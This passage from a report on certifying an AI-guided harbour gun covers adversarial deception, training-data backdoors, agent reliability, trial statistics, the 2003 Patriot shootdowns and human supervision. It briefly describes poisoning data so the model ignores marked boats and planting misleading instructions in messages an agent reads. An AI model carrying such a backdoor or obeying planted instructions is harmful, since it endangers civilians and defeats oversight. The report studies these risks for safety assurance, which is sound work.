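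### Deliberate deception

An enemy can choose what the camera sees, and small changes to a picture that a person would barely notice can alter a model's output. Patterns painted on real objects sometimes have the same effect. Someone with access to the training data could also train the model to ignore boats that carry a certain mark. Ordinary tests would not find this, because none of the test boats would carry the mark.

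An enemy could use deception to get an explosive boat past the gun. It could also make a fishing boat look like a target so that the gun fires on civilians, which the enemy might want for propaganda. The speed check helps prevent this because it doesn't depend on the camera. The navy should also record where every training picture came from and employ testers to try to fool the gun.

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argues that methods from civilian engineering still need testing against real adversaries. It proposes adversarial testing as a basic step for 2026 and 2027, and an open robustness benchmark between 2027 and 2029. Until that benchmark exists, an assessor has no standard score to ask for and must judge how hard the testers tried to make the system fail.

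### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools help people see how a model reached an answer. Some highlight the parts of an image that most affected the answer. Others look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a particular concept, such as a person in a boat.

These tools are good at finding faults. If the navy filmed all its empty boats on a range with orange buoys, a tool might show that the model was relying on the buoys, and the developers could then collect better pictures. But even if the tool shows that the model relied on the driver's seat, as it should, the model may still rely on something else next time.

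Developers therefore rely mostly on tests. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that even the developers of the most advanced AI systems cannot interpret the systems' internal mechanisms, and mainly observe how they respond to selected inputs. The gun's model would be far smaller, but nobody could fully explain it either.

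Designing the model so that people can check part of its work may be more useful. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system for eye disease that produces a map of the scan before making a diagnosis, and clinicians can examine the map by itself. The gun's model could similarly outline the hull, the seats and any people before deciding whether the boat was crewed. A tester could then see if the model had mistaken a driver for a fuel can, even when its final answer was right.

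### Frozen or learning?

All this evidence applies to one version of the model. If the gun kept learning in service, its parameters might change after the first night's traffic, and nobody would know which test results still held. It would also lack reliable feedback. After it destroyed a boat, the navy might never learn who had been aboard, so the gun could learn from its mistakes as if they were successes. An enemy could also send harmless fast boats past it every day until it learned to ignore them.

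The Military Aviation Authority advises keeping early models fixed because it expects systems that adapt in use to bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them. AMLAS also deals mainly with models that finish learning before deployment.

Spayne and colleagues at Cranfield, by contrast, define a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of learning" to find, distinguish and engage targets. A certifier should not adopt that definition, because it would leave out a gun with a frozen model, which falls into the same gap between the two existing certificates. The disagreement matters less in practice, because the team's plan to improve the training data with live data can work with a model that stays frozen between releases.

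A frozen model can become outdated because the enemy keeps changing its boats. Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox", in which forces buy hardware over decades but may need to update its AI models within days or hours. This is a good reason to prepare the tests and data in advance so that testers can check a new version quickly, but it does not justify letting the gun update its own model.

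### Language models and agents

A frozen model can still behave differently from one week to the next if the system around it has a memory. This is one difficulty with agents built on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions on almost any subject. An agent combines such a model with tools and a memory so that it can pursue a goal over many steps.

Suppose the navy used an AI agent to decide when the harbour gun's line of fire was clear. The agent might read shipping notices, search the port's records and conclude that the evening ferry was not running. If one notice was out of date, the gun could fire towards a ferry even if every later step was sensible. An enemy might also plant misleading instructions in a message the agent was likely to read. Testers could not list everything someone might write, the way they could list 2,880 combinations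 of boats and weather.

AMLAS offers limited help here because Paterson and colleagues mainly address conventional models, such as image classifiers. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, such as that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. The properties of agents weaken all eight assumptions. The study covers command and control, where software mostly advises commanders. The problem would be at least as serious in a weapon that fires without waiting for a commander.

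Armed forces are adopting agents anyway. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Agents that present options don't make the decision to fire, but they can still influence which targets a commander considers.

Opinions differ on whether to exclude such models. The AI Now Institute's proposed moratorium on military AI would cover them. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre raises cybersecurity concerns about the rapid adoption of untested AI, including language models and agents. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for specific rules for AI-driven weapons, which existing frameworks do not distinguish from conventional autonomous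 weapons. Richard and colleagues, who do not propose a ban, think evidence could support narrow claims about an agent with a bounded mission and enforceable constraints, provided testing methods mature, but they find no support for broad claims about how a whole system will behave.

The case for excluding language models from the harbour gun is strong, because an image model and a radar can do the job and testers can examine both far more thoroughly than an agent. The certificate should forbid a language model from choosing targets, changing the operating limits, or signalling to the gun or its officer that the line of fire is clear. The navy could still use one to suggest hazards for the log or awkward scenes for the testers to film, since engineers can check each suggestion before anyone acts on it.

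## How much testing is enough

Good training data and a careful development log don't show how often the finished gun will fire on a fisherman, so testers have to measure it. They let harmless craft enter the zone while the gun runs with its trigger disconnected, and count a failure each time it tries to fire. A few dozen trials would expose a very bad gun, but the certificate allows the gun to fire on only 1 in 100,000 harmless craft. A gun with ten times that error rate would make a mistake only about once every five years, so a few dozen trials would almost certainly miss the problem.

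### The number of trials

Suppose the gun fires on a fraction *p* of harmless craft. It judges one craft correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* craft in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want *n* to be large enough that a gun with an unacceptable error rate would probably fail at least once. If they want to catch such a gun with confidence *C*, they set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and take logarithms:

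*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95 per cent confidence, ln(1 − *C*) is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. The testers therefore need about 3/*p* trials, all without a failure.

In the invented harbour, the sentries fire on 1 in 20,000 harmless craft, or one every ten years. Showing that the gun is no worse takes about 59,900 trials with no failures, or about 94,900 trials if one fails.

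| Highest acceptable rate | Wrongful engagements in the harbour | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 a year | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 5 years | 30,000 | 47,400 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 every 10 years | 59,900 | 94,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 50 years | 299,600 | 474,400 |

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a gun exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The chance that a gun that passes is good enough need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how good such guns usually are.

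The test is also hard for good guns to pass. A gun that fires on 1 in 40,000 craft, half the permitted rate, has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 59,900 trials. To have a 75 per cent chance of passing, a gun needs a rate about a tenth of the permitted one.

Testers should decide in advance what they will do after a failure. Suppose they plan 59,900 trials, see one failure, and only then extend the test to 94,900. This gives a gun exactly at the limit a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

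The figures for one failure also apply only if nobody changes the gun, and developers will want to fix whatever went wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. They see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Later fixes also tend to help less, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In their data from a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

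### When attacks are rare

If a gun completes 3,000 trials without a wrongful engagement, the trials support only the claim that its wrongful engagement rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, or two a year in this harbour. A gun that stops 95 per cent of hostile boats makes about 1.9 correct engagements a year here, so the evidence is compatible with a gun that fires on harmless craft slightly more often than on hostile ones. The gun may be far better than that, but these trials cannot show it.

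The ratio of wrongful to correct engagements rises as attacks become rarer. In a decade with a single attack, the same error rate would allow twenty wrongful engagements and at most one correct one. With two attacks a year, the navy would need about 28,400 trials without an error to be confident that nine in ten of the gun's engagements would be correct.

Showing that the gun stops hostile boats takes far fewer trials. The certificate requires it to stop 19 out of 20, and 59 successes in a row are enough to support that. A report of "3,059 trials without a failure" could therefore contain enough evidence about attackers but very little about fishermen.

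### The classic limits

Aviation engineers reached the limits of testing decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000. They concluded that testing cannot establish such low failure rates.

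Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by calculating how likely a system with a clean record is to keep working. If an observer knows only that a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, its chance of running for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. If we count craft instead of hours, a gun with 3,000 clean trials has a 13 per cent chance of getting through the next ten years' traffic without a wrongful engagement. With 59,900, the chance is 75 per cent.

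The harbour gun is an easier case than the flight computer, because its permitted error rate is much higher and it judges only five or six craft a day. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can check quickly. They calculate that a system with one input a month would need 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They add that someone must decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the test. A computer could test the gun's software on recordings of 59,900 craft fairly quickly, but one harbour would take thirty years to supply that many.

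Engineers disagree about whether to attempt such figures for software at all. Lohn quotes the American military safety standard, which calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. But Ashmore (2014), who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in some cases, though not all. Where they can, the figure helps to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, whereas a team that merely follows a standard may miss a way to reduce it. The figure looks worth having for the gun's treatment of ordinary traffic, because testers can count the craft and any attempt to fire on one is plainly a failure.

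### How an enemy breaks the assumptions

The formula works only if the trials are independent, the craft resemble those the gun will meet in service, and the gun stays the same. Careless testers can violate any of these conditions, and an enemy has good reason to violate all of them.

Trials are independent if the result of one does not make the same result more likely in the next. 1,000 passes by one test boat on a calm afternoon are not independent, so they count for little more than one. Failures in war are not independent either. Once a disguise gets one explosive boat past the gun, the enemy will use it on the next ten, and 59 successes against undisguised boats will not predict how the gun performs against them.

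Trials must also match real use, because an error rate is an average over a particular mix of traffic. Suppose the gun always fires at speedboats with a striped awning, and 1 in 20,000 harmless craft has one. The gun would meet an error limit of 1 in 20,000. But an enemy who discovered the fault could give striped awnings to civilian boat owners, and the gun would then fire on every speedboat that used one. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, even when no enemy is exploiting a fault.

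The gun changes whenever its developers retrain the model, and they will have to retrain it as new enemy boats appear. If they do so every month, one harbour supplies about 167 harmless craft between versions, enough to support a rate no lower than 1 in 56. Testers can replay old recordings to each new version, provided the developers have not trained on them, but those recordings will not include the latest boats. Purchasing rules may not help much. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI programme through the Pentagon's software purchasing rules and found weak or missing guidance on when to retrain a model and how to manage a decline in its performance.

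The certificate should therefore state an error rate for ordinary traffic only. It should treat deception as a separate hazard with its own tests and safeguards, and claim no rate for it, because testers cannot randomly sample tricks that an enemy has yet to invent. Even the rate for ordinary traffic deserves some suspicion. In a workshop talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) said that expensive analyses claiming extremely rare accidents are often wrong, though not out of malice. Running more trials of the same kind would not correct a mistaken assumption about the traffic.

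### Fifty identical guns

Suppose the navy installs the same gun in fifty similar harbours. Together they meet 100,000 harmless craft a year, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 means five wrongful engagements a year. If the public will tolerate only one every ten years across all fifty harbours, the rate must fall to 1 in a million, and demonstrating that takes about three million clean trials. Aviation's extreme safety targets come from the same arithmetic. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

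Monitoring ordinary traffic with all fifty guns, their triggers disconnected, also speeds up testing, because together they record 59,900 craft in about seven months. This is a strong reason to install them in this mode first. Testers should still report results for each harbour separately, because the mix of traffic differs.

Copies of a model share its faults, so the average rate does not describe the whole danger. Suppose a new kind of jet ski, with a windscreen that hides the rider, enters each of the fifty harbours on the same holiday. If fifty human gunners each have a 1 in 50 chance of mistaking it for a target, they will probably fire on no more than two of the jet skis in total. Now suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that the guns' shared model has this fault. The average is again one wrongful engagement, but the guns will fire on either none of the jet skis or all fifty.

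Lohn also notes that human operators vary, which gives some protection against failure across a whole fleet. They differ from AI in this respect only by degree, since gunners who learn from the same manual share some mistakes.

Buying models from two suppliers would help less than the navy might hope, because both models may fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. On average, a version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, any two versions would have failed together on about one input in two million, but joint failures were far more common. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. For example, a driver lying under a tarpaulin is likely to be hard to see on any camera, whoever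 trained the model.

Introducing the guns in stages is a more dependable safeguard. The navy could arm one gun, then five, then the rest, and disarm all of them after any wrongful engagement until investigators know whether the others have the same fault. This leaves the harbours without their guns during an investigation, so each harbour needs sentries who can take over.

### Simulation

The Department of Defense recommends extensive simulation, along with tests that combine real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. A simulator can test the gun on a million simulated boats overnight, but those runs count as trials only if the simulator matches reality.

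To check this, testers should run the same scenes live and in simulation. They should record the simulator's prediction before each live run, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. The scenes should include some in which the gun fails, because a simulator that matches reality only on easy passes is of little use. Testers should also compare details, such as when the model first detects a person and how its scores change as the boat approaches, because the gun can hold fire in both runs for completely different reasons.

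The number of live comparisons limits what simulation can prove. Whenever the gun makes a mistake in the real harbour, either it also makes that mistake in simulation or the simulation wrongly shows a pass. The real error rate therefore cannot exceed the simulated rate plus the rate of false passes. If testers compare 3,000 live scenes with their simulations and find no false passes, then by the same formula as before, they can be confident only that false passes occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenes. Even a million clean simulated runs would then support only the claim that the real error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which is hardly better than the 3,000 live scenes would support alone. To support a limit of 1 in 20,000, testers would need about 59,900 live comparisons, which is as many live tests as they were trying to avoid.

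Simulation is more reliable where engineers understand the physics. They can calculate where a missed round will land from its speed, the angle of the barrel and the wind, and check the calculation with a modest number of shots. No comparable theory predicts how spray on a rider's jacket will affect a trained model's output. For testing the model, simulation is mainly useful for finding failures that testers can then try to reproduce on the water.

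### Tests aimed at weak points

Suppose 1 in 100 harmless craft arrives in low sun and heavy spray, which are likely to make the gun fire on them by mistake. Testers who relied on random traffic would have to watch 300,000 craft to see 3,000 such arrivals. If they stage 3,000 instead and the gun never fires, they can be confident that it fires on no more than 1 in 1,000 harmless craft in those conditions. Since these craft are a hundredth of the harmless traffic, they add at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate of mistaken firing.

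The other 99 per cent of scenes still need their own evidence, but recording ordinary traffic costs little. A sensible plan is therefore to stage the hard scenes and record the easy ones. This plan works only if the navy knows how common each kind of scene is, and those proportions may change in wartime.

Passing a hard test does not guarantee that the gun will pass an easier one. A bridge that carries twice its normal load will carry the normal load, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that software fails because of particular combinations of events, not too much of some identifiable stress. A model that works in heavy spray could still fail in light spray at an unusual angle. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists test methods that include automated searches for outliers and tests at the boundaries of a system's performance. These are good ways to find such combinations, but a search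 that finds none does not produce an error rate.

### Narrower limits

The speed check and the restriction to alerts both leave the model fewer craft to judge, which also cuts the number of trials. Each row below allows one wrongful engagement every fifty years, assuming the speed check never fails:

| When the gun may fire | Harmless craft the model judges each year | Permitted error rate | Clean trials |
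|---|---|---|---|
| All year, with no speed check | 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 299,600 |
| All year, only at craft doing 30 knots or more | 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| During alerts, a tenth of the year, only at craft doing 30 knots or more | 10 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |

The two-hundredfold saving leaves some people at too much risk, because the speed check protects fishermen but not someone on a fast jet ski. In the second row, a rider who enters the zone ten times a year has a 1 in 500 chance of being killed each year if the gun always kills when it fires. That is twenty times the limit Starr proposed for individual risk. In the last row, the same rider enters the active zone only once a year, but each visit is ten times as dangerous, so the annual risk is the same.

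To show that the rider's risk is within Starr's limit, testers would need 299,600 trials with fast craft without a failure in the second case and about 30,000 in the third. Alternatively, the navy could use a patrol boat and a barrier to keep jet skis out during alerts. The harbour gun's certificate should therefore set a separate limit for fast harmless craft.

### Evidence from before the trials

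A certifier usually has some evidence before testing begins. The supplier may have built good models before, and an earlier version of the gun may have a clean record. Bayesian methods combine such evidence with new trials. Before the trials, the certifier states the probability that the gun is good enough, and each clean trial raises that probability slightly.

The danger is that an optimistic starting belief can do most of the work. Conservative Bayesian methods ask the certifier for only a limited claim, then assume the least favourable version of everything else. Suppose the certifier is 90 per cent confident, before any trials, that the gun fires on no more than 1 in 200,000 harmless craft. The limit is 1 in 20,000. The conservative assumption is that a good gun is only just as good as claimed and a bad gun is only just over the limit, because those two are the hardest to tell apart.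 After *n* clean trials:

odds that the gun is good = starting odds × ((1 − 1/200,000) / (1 − 1/20,000))ⁿ

A certifier who starts out 90 per cent sure that the gun is within the limit (odds of 9 to 1) needs about 16,600 clean trials to become 95 per cent sure (19 to 1). One who starts at 80 per cent needs about 34,600, and one who starts at 50 per cent needs about 65,400. The last figure is higher than 59,900 because it is harder to establish how likely this particular gun is to be good than how likely a bad gun is to pass.

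Few certifiers could justify starting with 90 per cent confidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded in all *k* of its previous uses and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success next time is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). A 90 per cent chance therefore requires eight successes in eight uses. Here, each success would be an earlier model that fired on no more than 1 in 200,000 harmless craft, and confirming one such success would take about 599,000 error-free trials. The eight projects would also have to resemble the new one, and engineers had no accepted way to measure similarity. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining evidence raises confidence, but not dramatically.

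Earlier evidence is therefore better for deciding whether a gun is ready for trials than for reducing the number of trials. If the certifier does use it to run fewer trials, the certificate should state the starting belief, the reasons for it and how many trials would otherwise have been needed.

### Who will check the trials?

Someone independent of the supplier has to check that the trials were realistic and that the report includes every failure. In the United States, the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation does much of this work. It oversees tests of weapons in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam.

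In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and that the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

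*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff took on more programmes, some of them outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

| | Before the order | After it |
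|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, then 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 in 2024 | 173 in 2025 |

These are GAO's figures. A letter to Hegseth from Democrats in Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites the same audit and puts the starting total at 126 civilian posts. The testing office also had reasons besides the staff cuts for shortening its list of programmes. The warnings about hidden defects come largely from the testing office's staff, who know the work well but also have an interest in how large the office is.

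The gap is widest for weapons that the Pentagon buys through its "middle tier" route, which fields equipment faster by skipping some of the usual steps. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes. Its staff told the auditors that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. An autonomous weapon bought this way might therefore reach troops without the office examining its trials. Lugo and Davis put the Pentagon's portfolio for autonomy and AI at $13.4 billion for the 2026 financial year.

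Private companies have gained more access to test ranges. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that in July 2025 most commercial firms still could not test in conditions like those in the field. By August 2026 the US Army was letting private drone makers request time on its ranges without a government contract, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is letting private drone makers test weapons*. Suppliers can therefore run more trials of their own, while fewer independent officials are available to check them.

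In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for improving tests, such as involving testers while a programme is still being planned and using more digital twins, which are detailed computer models of particular weapons. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had not acted on any of them by 12 August 2026.

Outsiders can also now see less of the results. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, attributes the removal to fear that other countries could use AI to find weaknesses in American weapons. The worry is reasonable because the reports describe defects and AI can search 25 years of them quickly. But the law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and secrecy also makes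 it harder for allies and the public to learn of faults. On 17 August, POGO, a watchdog group, found that only the links were gone and the files were still on the Pentagon's site, and it published its own copies.

A British certifier assessing an American weapon can no longer assume that there is a public report on it or that an independent office has examined its trials. The purchase contract should give the certifier the full trial records, including the conditions, software version and result of every run. With only a pass mark and a total, the certifier could not tell whether 59,900 different craft went past the gun or the same boat did so 59,900 times.

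## How far a human supervisor can be counted on

Showing that the harbour gun's model is wrong about no more than 1 in 5,000 fast harmless craft takes 15,000 trials without a mistake. A supplier might try to avoid most of them by pointing to the supervisor, who watches the gun and can stop it. If the supervisor caught nine in ten of the model's mistakes, the model could be wrong about 1 in 500, which takes only 1,500 trials to show. Supporting the nine-in-ten claim at 95 per cent confidence would take only 29 successful interventions in a row. Because those 29 interventions could replace 13,500 trials, a supplier will be tempted to make them easy.

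A supervisor who is to stop a wrongful engagement has to get through four steps, and then the stop itself has to work:

| Step | How it fails | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nothing has happened for six hours | Send a staged craft late in a watch, without warning |
| Understand | The screen shows the gun's label and little else | Ask the supervisor what the craft is and how they know |
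| Decide | The supervisor assumes the gun is right, or fears blame for stopping it | Mix cases where the gun is wrong with cases where it is right |
| Act in time | A second craft appears | Time every response, and report the slowest as well as the average |
| Stop the gun | The link or the button is faulty | Press it during live firing on a range, and again with the link cut |

The staged cases should resemble mistakes that the model really makes, because a supervisor who catches 29 obvious mistakes may miss most of the ones that matter. For example, if spray hides a jet ski's rider from the camera, a supervisor watching the camera's picture can't see the rider either.

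### The time budget

The supervisor gets only part of the 34 seconds that a hostile boat takes to reach the 300-metre line. The figures below are invented, but testers could measure each of them.

| Use of the time | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The radar detects the craft and establishes its track | 3 |
| The model classifies it, and the camera and radar agree | 5 |
| The gun fires, the rounds arrive, and a second burst follows if the first misses | 9 |
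| A stop order takes effect | 1 |
| Left for the supervisor | 16 |

Suppose the supervisor needs two seconds to notice the alarm, six to study the picture, three to decide and one to press the button. That takes 12 seconds and leaves four to spare. If two craft arrive together, the supervisor needs another ten seconds for the second and runs out of time. The gun is certified to engage up to three craft at once, so a safety case that relies on the supervisor would have to lower that limit to one.

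The supervisor gets even those 16 seconds only if the gun waits to fire after its model has classified the boat. To give the full 16 seconds, the gun has to hold fire until the boat is about 485 metres away, which leaves no time for a third burst. The certificate should therefore specify the delay, and testers should measure how many hostile boats the gun stops with that delay.

The navy could easily give the supervisor more time by showing each fast craft earlier. The gun is not allowed to fire beyond the buoys, but its sensors can detect craft farther out. Tracking craft from 2,000 metres would add 49 seconds, leaving the supervisor about 65 seconds, enough for three boats. However, the supervisor would also see more false alarms from craft that turn away before the buoys, and at that distance the camera may not show whether anyone is aboard.

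A supervisor who has time to study a craft and veto the shot usually has time to approve the shot instead. With a veto, the gun fires if the person does nothing, whereas a gun that needs approval would hold fire. So the more time the navy claims its supervisor has, the harder it is to justify in the safety case letting the gun fire without approval.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The battery's radar display had shown the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at the soldiers.

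The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) presents the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, most likely because of a power failure not shown in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had limited information about what else was in the air.

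The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had trained them mainly on generic threats, with little on false alarms. The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This should worry a certifier more than negligence would, because a more disciplined crew would have done the same.

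Commanders then wanted another check before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, where they could not fire until someone made them ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode the order made the first available launcher fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

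The official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from the account in which an officer did not know, or forgot, what the order would do. According to the summary, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Their matching reports made all three more confident in the same mistake, and the command centre ordered the launch. A second supervisor watching the harbour gun's screen might therefore add much less safety than the navy expects, because both supervisors could make the same mistake.

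The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The board put this at 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, whereas the harbour has 1,000 harmless craft for each hostile boat.

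The inquiries recommended changes to the equipment and to how people were trained to use it. The RAF wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure, and a check of each aircraft's signal after take-off. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the US Army's own board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board also criticised the Army for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to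 track aircraft.

The Army changed its training afterwards to teach crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But by 2017, according to Hawley, it had not lengthened the training much, and similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

The Patriot crews showed automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Recent experiments on military personnel have found less automation bias than Patriot's history suggests.

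In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young civilians from nine countries who had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

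Cadets changed their answer 6.5 per cent of the time, and civilians 11.6 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, in a similar ratio.) Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. It made almost no difference to cadets whether the source was an AI or a person.

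Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may help. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that people who can do a task have less reason to take advice about it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Either explanation is a reason for the navy to use supervisors who can recognise boats without the gun's help.

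*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found aversion to AI to be the greater problem. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. They tended to distrust the AI, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage, but distrusted it less when it explained its recommendations. Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre also suggest that people sometimes ignore an AI's data entirely.

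A supervisor's distrust of the AI can protect fishermen from being fired on by mistake, but it can also get sailors killed. Suppose the gun alone would stop 95 per cent of hostile boats, and the supervisor wrongly vetoes one justified engagement in ten. Together they stop only 85.5 per cent, too few to meet the gun's certificate. Testers therefore have to count the justified engagements a supervisor vetoes as well as the mistaken ones the supervisor lets through.

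People in these experiments only had to respond when asked a question, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the whole survey. A supervisor at the harbour has to stay alert for months, and if the model meets its limit of 1 in 5,000, it will make a mistake with a fast harmless craft about once in fifty years. The American general who asked for Hawley's help described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied more on automation that was always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied. This suggests that as the gun improves, its supervisor will probably get worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

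The navy can measure how reliable its supervisors are before it arms the gun. While the gun records ordinary traffic with its trigger disconnected, supervisors could stand normal watches, and testers could send staged craft past them at random. The results would apply only to crews with similar training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system to show that organisations can use the same technology very differently. A foreign navy's good results with the same gun would therefore be weak evidence about British supervisors.

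### Real control and nominal control

Many people conclude from such accidents that armed forces should strengthen human control. The Defense Science Board wanted more human control over Patriot, and the ICRC holds that people must be able to intervene in time and switch an autonomous weapon off. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that over-automation is a choice, and that the Pentagon should restore training in the human skills it has let decline.

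Hawley, who spent years trying to make supervision work, is more pessimistic. In Hawley's experience, officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet the requirement for "positive human control". Hawley also says that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. If so, a safety case that relies on such a crew appears to cover the weapon's decisions to fire but leaves them unexamined.

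Control can also come to exist in name only before the supervisor sees anything. War on the Rocks (2026) describes targeting systems that present a single best target after software has filtered out the alternatives, so the commander never learns there were others. At the harbour, a screen that marked a craft "uncrewed, 99 per cent" and hid the raw picture would have the same effect. Some weapons give the supervisor no chance to intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that autonomy is most useful where communications fail and no human can act as a fail-safe.

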